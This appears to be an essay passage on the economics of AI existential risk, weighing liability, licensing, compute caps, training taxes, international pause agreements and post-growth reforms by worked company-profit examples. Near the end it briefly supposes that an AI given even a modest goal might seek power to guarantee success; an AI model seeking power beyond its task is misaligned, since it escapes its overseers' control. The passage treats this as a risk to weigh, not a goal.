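Governments have put little money into AI safety compared with what the danger may justify. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For Britain, that would be roughly £30 billion a year. The government has announced £700 million in its last two spending rounds, which must also pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals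 and councils.

### How rules would change a company's gain

A rule that removes the threat from a rival doesn't have to take away all of a company's gain from the next model. In the earlier example of pre-emption, a company built the next model only because a rival would otherwise have built it. Building it left the company with $8 billion a year, compared with $3 billion if the rival had built it instead. The rival stood to gain just $2 billion a year.

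Now suppose that a rule adds $3 billion a year to the cost of building the model. The rival would lose money and drop out. The company would then earn $5 billion by building the model and $10 billion by stopping, so it would stop too. It would have paid the extra $3 billion if the rival had kept building. The rival might expect to earn much more than $2 billion a year from a superintelligence, and the extra cost would then have to be much higher to make it drop out.

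**Liability** would make a company pay for harm to others. If the next model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, full liability would cost the company $10 billion a year on average. But a company worth $300 billion couldn't pay more than that, so its expected cost would be only $3 billion. Liability is therefore a stronger deterrent for a company that bounded AI has made rich. Compulsory insurance could make poorer companies pay the full expected cost in advance, if any insurer were willing to cover the risk. Liability wouldn't deter a company from risking human extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim.

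Licensing would require a company to show that a model was safe before going ahead. Companies would expect to earn less from a model that might never get a licence, and companies that were good at safety would have an advantage. The licence would have to cover training as well as sales, or a company could still use an unlicensed model privately.

**Limits on computing power** would stop a company from training a larger model no matter how much it expected to earn. They would also make stopping less costly, since the company could use the spare chips to serve customers. A tax on training would leave the choice to the company. If the tax doubled the cost of the next model from $6 billion to $12 billion, a company expecting $8 billion in income from it would not train it, but one expecting $20 billion would. Better algorithms would gradually weaken both measures, as they would Aguirre's caps.

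**Verified agreements** between countries can cover rivals that national laws can't reach. If a foreign company could still build the next model, the company in the example would again have to choose between $8 billion and $3 billion, and its government might well exempt it from the rules. Bostrom describes a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle. A permanent ban would need much stricter enforcement, because a country that cheated would have no competition. Bostrom worries that such enforcement could eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. Even a short pause could backfire if chips and algorithms kept improving, because AI might advance very suddenly once the pause ended.

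### Giving up growth as a goal

The claim that companies will stop once they earn enough assumes that some amount would be enough for them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI will be much more dangerous if people develop it in an economy whose goal is endless growth. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They want to build an economy that "satisfices", which means reaching a sufficient level of several things at once rather than maximising any one of them.

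One proposal is to turn the main AI labs into non-profits under collective ownership, or replace them with a public institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under this proposal, governments would also cap the energy or computing power that AI uses, tax applications that need a lot of resources, and favour tools over agents.

These reforms would remove one of the pressures on AI companies. A non-profit lab has no shareholders who invested in the expectation of growth, so it could live on the income from bounded AI. But people also pursue superintelligence for reasons other than profit. OpenAI was a non-profit when its founders set out to develop AI before Google did, and the United States government built the hydrogen bomb without a commercial motive. Public ownership could make rivalry between countries worse unless they agreed to develop AI together, which would take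 about as much trust as agreeing to a verified ban.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that an AI asked to keep everyone within social and environmental limits is less likely to cause a disaster than one asked to maximise GDP. This is doubtful, because even an AI with a modest goal might seek power to make sure it succeeds.

A long-standing objection to replacing markets is that planners can't do the calculations needed to run an economy efficiently. O'Neill and colleagues reply that AGI might remove this limit. Their reform would then depend on a technology they consider dangerous to develop under the present system. Planners would also need to know what people want, which more computing power doesn't by itself reveal.

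Time is another problem. O'Neill and colleagues cite a forecast that the first general AI will arrive in 2032, and few countries have ever changed their whole economic system that quickly. But caps and taxes don't have to wait for the rest of the programme. A government that still wanted growth could limit the training of more capable models, and this would be easier if bounded AI were already speeding up growth.
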